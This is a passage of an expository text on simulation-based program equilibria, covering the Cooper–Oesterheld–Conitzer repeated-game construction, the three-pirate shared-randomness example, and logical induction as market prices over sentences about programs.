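With three players, Oesterheld's program may never halt. If it cooperates outright with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise simulates both opponents, each run starts an average of 1.9 more runs, and the whole computation has only about a 5% chance of finishing. Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this, but the program then can't distinguish a player who defected first from one who was punishing someone else.

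In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve both problems by having the programs simulate a repeated game. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the number of imaginary earlier rounds. If T is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players in each earlier round, giving them the same sequence with some of the beginning removed. Their counts are therefore smaller, so the simulations can be at most T levels deep. The program then has the whole simulated history and can punish whoever defected first. It has to store the results of its simulations, because repeating them would make the expected running time infinite for small ε. With storage, that time grows only as a fixed power of 1/ε if the rule for choosing actions is fast.

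If all the programs read the same random sequence, they can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. They cannot always do so if each program reads a separate sequence.

Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who grabs the gold can get 14, but if the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Since the others can hold any pirate to 9, Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which each gets 10. Suppose the first pirate's program grabs the gold with probability ¾, using the same random number to decide in every simulated round. The others' simulations then show it grabbing in all the rounds or in none. A quarter of the time their simulations show only cooperation, and they have to cooperate. But the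 programs use separate random sequences, so the first pirate's real program may still be grabbing the gold. Whatever punishment the others choose, the first pirate gets at least 10.65 on average, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium of these programs.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based method can sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. This limitation disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has this form, since a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Exactly which outcomes simulation-based methods can sustain without shared randomness in general is still an open question.

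### Logical induction

FairBot either finds a proof or learns nothing, and a simulation reveals an action only once it halts. Logical induction gives a program probabilities to use in the meantime. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including "This program outputs 0 on this input", and revises the probabilities each day as a slow theorem prover produces results. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent such uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them, including the 87,653rd digit of π.

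The probabilities are the unexploitable market prices described earlier, for shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true. Suppose an opponent's program plays heads in every game but takes years to run. If the price of "It plays heads today" stayed at 60 cents, a trader could keep buying shares and eventually gain 40 cents on each, so the price must approach $1 long before anyone can finish the runs. When no efficient strategy can find a pattern, the price settles at the observed frequency, such as 10 cents for the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7.

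A logical inductor can also form accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and about programs designed to defeat it. Suppose an opponent computes the inductor's price for "The opponent plays heads today", then plays heads if the price is below ½ and tails otherwise. If the price stayed clearly below ½, traders would profit by buying, and if it stayed clearly above ½, they would profit by selling. So the price approaches ½, the same probability that a reflective oracle gives the liar, even though this opponent is deterministic. The opponent still plays the side to which the inductor assigns the lower probability. The diagonal argument applied to predictors that must name the right output every time, but a logical inductor only has to avoid prices that efficient traders can exploit forever.

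A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable. The beliefs they converge to are logically consistent but only limit-computable, like the most computable reflective oracles. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the known bounds on the speed of convergence are poor and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, so there is no guarantee that its predictions will be accurate in any single game.

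Logical induction isn't a method of making decisions either. A causal agent that used a logical inductor's forecasts would still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its payoff from defecting is 1 higher whatever probability it gives to the opponent's cooperation. Sustaining cooperation would require the agent's action to depend on its forecast of the opponent, as FairBot's action depends on a proof. Filan regards proof-based cooperation as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, though not necessarily proofs. He hopes something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, but doesn't know whether it does.
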